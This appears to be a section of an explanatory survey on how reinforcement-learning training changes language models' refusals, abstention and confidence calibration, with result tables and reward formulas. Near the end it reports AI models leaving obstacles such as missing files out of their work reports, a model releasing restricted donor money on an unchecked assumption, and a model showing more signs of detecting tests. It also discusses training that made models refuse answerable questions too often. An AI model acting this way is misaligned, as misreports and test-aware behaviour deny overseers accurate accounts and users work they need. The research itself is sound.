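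On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the questions before training and 8% afterwards. Across the four models and three test sets, all twelve refusal rates after training were 16% or lower, and nine were 2% or lower. The models already refused few questions early in training, at average rates between 0% and 20%, so reinforcement learning seems to have made an existing weakness worse.

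Every problem in the ordinary training set had an answer, so refusing never earned a reward. When Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on those, the same Qwen model refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on ordinary grade-school problems was 85%, compared with 90% after training without the unanswerable problems. The smallest model hardly changed when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, and needed 30%.

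The training also carried over to unanswerable factual questions, where the Qwen model refused 99% of the time instead of 9%. The model may have learned to refuse too often. The tests would not have detected this, because they included no answerable factual questions and a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. In a sample checked by hand, about 13% of the altered training problems were not properly unanswerable, so training sometimes rewarded the model for refusing a sound question.

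Recognising that a question is faulty is also different from recognising that one can't solve a sound question. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards a model for refusing an unanswerable question, and adds 0.7 if the model correctly explains what is missing. But on an answerable question, the model loses 1 point for saying "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. A model that believes a question has an answer should therefore always guess, and the incentive to guess is stronger than in ordinary RLVR.

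### Other training has a similar effect

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that costs such as models refusing less often are neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR. They compared models on factual questions, measuring both accuracy and calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

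The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets 50% right. Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.12.

| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
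|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B, distilled from R1 | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B, distilled from R1 | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

Accuracy and calibration here are measured only on questions that all the compared models attempted. These sets of questions differ between model families, so the counts can be compared only within a family.

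Abstention fell about as much in the distilled models, which had only imitated examples, as in the models trained by reinforcement learning. The distilled models may have picked up the habit of guessing from R1, whose training did include reinforcement learning, so this doesn't rule out RLVR as a cause. Calibration got worse at 14 billion parameters, barely changed between the ordinary 32B model and the one trained by reinforcement learning, and improved from V3 to R1.

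According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), tests on AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets, showed that training for reasoning made models an average of 24% worse at abstaining, even in subjects the training had covered. That average comes from only two pairs of models.

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests deduct points for a wrong answer, as some school exams do. The question would state a confidence threshold $t$, and a wrong answer would cost $t/(1-t)$ points. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering is worth

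$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 gives 3, and 0.9 gives 9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure should answer when the threshold is 0.75, where the answer is worth 0.2, and abstain when it is 0.9, where answering would lose a point on average.

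Stating the confidence threshold for answering lets the same model withhold an uncertain answer about a drug dose but offer uncertain ideas in a brainstorming session. If the threshold is hidden, only a model that is always right can do best at every threshold.

The proposal is about tests, but others have used similar penalties as training rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods. TruthRL uses GRPO with a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. The paper's own method allows fine control of the confidence target and largely preserved the models' general abilities in the paper's tests.

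A penalty for wrong answers can also stop a model from learning. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a theory of how this happens, and the basic problem follows from GRPO's formulas. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and abstaining scores 0. If an untrained model solves a problem in 30% of attempts, answering earns an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so training teaches the model to abstain. Once it abstains in all eight attempts, the rewards are identical, and the model stops learning from the problem before it has learned to solve it. According to the paper, the drift penalty can fail at the same time, so it may not pull the model back. Some developers have nevertheless reported success with rewards of this kind, so collapse is not inevitable.

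### Scoring stated confidence

Another option is to have the model always answer and also state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

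$$r=c-(q-c)^2$$

An answer given with full confidence scores 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. An answer given with zero confidence scores 0 either way.

Honesty pays best under this rule. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being correct, the average reward is

$$p\big[1-(1-q)^2\big]-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The second term is 0 when the stated confidence $q$ equals the true chance of being right, and any other value of $q$ lowers the reward. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. The remaining term, $p^2$, increases with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is still worth making, but only if the model states low confidence. It earns 0.01 on average at 10% confidence and −0.80 at 100%.

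The reward needs both the correctness part and the calibration part. With only the calibration part, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Some other ways of scoring confidence would cause the same problem even with the correctness part included. Under a logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stated with 50% confidence, would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, which is less than the 0 for a certainly wrong answer stated with zero confidence.

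The formula gives little reward for improvement on hard problems, because $p^2$ is almost flat when $p$ is small. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 10% adds 0.09 to the average reward in ordinary RLVR but only about 0.01 with this formula. *Abstention as an Action* proposes a similar reward and argues that correctness should count for more than calibration. If calibration counted half as much, the same improvement would add about 0.05.

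Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They trained other copies on 15,000 mathematics problems. The last column of the table gives the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, with 0.50 being no better than a coin toss:

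| Test | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Correct ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Mathematics | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Six other tests, after HotpotQA training | None | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
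| Six other tests, after HotpotQA training | RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other tests, after HotpotQA training | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Ordinary RLVR made calibration worse on unfamiliar tests but better on the kind of task used in training. That improvement probably came from higher accuracy, since an overconfident model becomes better calibrated when it is right more often. The RLVR model's confidence still did not help distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones.

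The reward reduced calibration error more than the extra reasoning did. On HotpotQA, telling the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without writing the analysis, when it used about as many tokens as the RLVR model.

A separate model trained to judge the RLVR model's answers was nearly as well calibrated as RLCR, and on mathematics it was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (0.78 against 0.67), but this approach requires running two large models. RLCR remained overconfident on unfamiliar questions and sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question.

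Damani and colleagues also found that when an RLCR-trained model answered a question several times, a vote weighted by its stated confidence in each answer was more accurate on average than an ordinary majority vote.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) makes a similar estimate of the chance of success from the reasoning so far, so that the model can abstain before it finishes. This could save a lot of text when a model is stuck in a loop, as in the problem about boxes. It works only if the estimate is good at the moment of stopping, which may be when it is hardest to get right. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for scientific research, cites evidence that abstention often fails when a model is most uncertain.

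### Errors that someone can catch

Suppose a model does 100 tasks and gets five wrong. If nothing distinguishes the five, a person has to check all 100 to find them. If the model flags four of the five, along with ten tasks it did correctly, the person can find those four by checking only 14 tasks. The flags don't make the model more accurate, but they remove most of the work of making its output reliable.

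Flagging assumptions would help with some of the mistakes in judgement described earlier. When Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 that a donor had restricted, a note that the only permission on file came from a programme director would have shown an accountant where the problem was. But the model would first have had to notice that it was making an assumption. Even a model that is well calibrated on average makes some errors with high confidence.

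A model can also fail to report a problem it noticed. OpenAI tested two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for this in November 2026 and described the testing in the "Blocker Deception" section of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Someone who reads a report that omits such an obstacle may assume the work is complete.

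Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, which suggests that the models can report obstacles but don't always do so unprompted. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) is wary of the similar scores on the other tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and he expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

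The summary of the system card that Mowshowitz discusses does not attribute the omissions to RLVR. A reward that counts only finished work could encourage them, but so could other parts of training, and comparing released models can't separate their effects.
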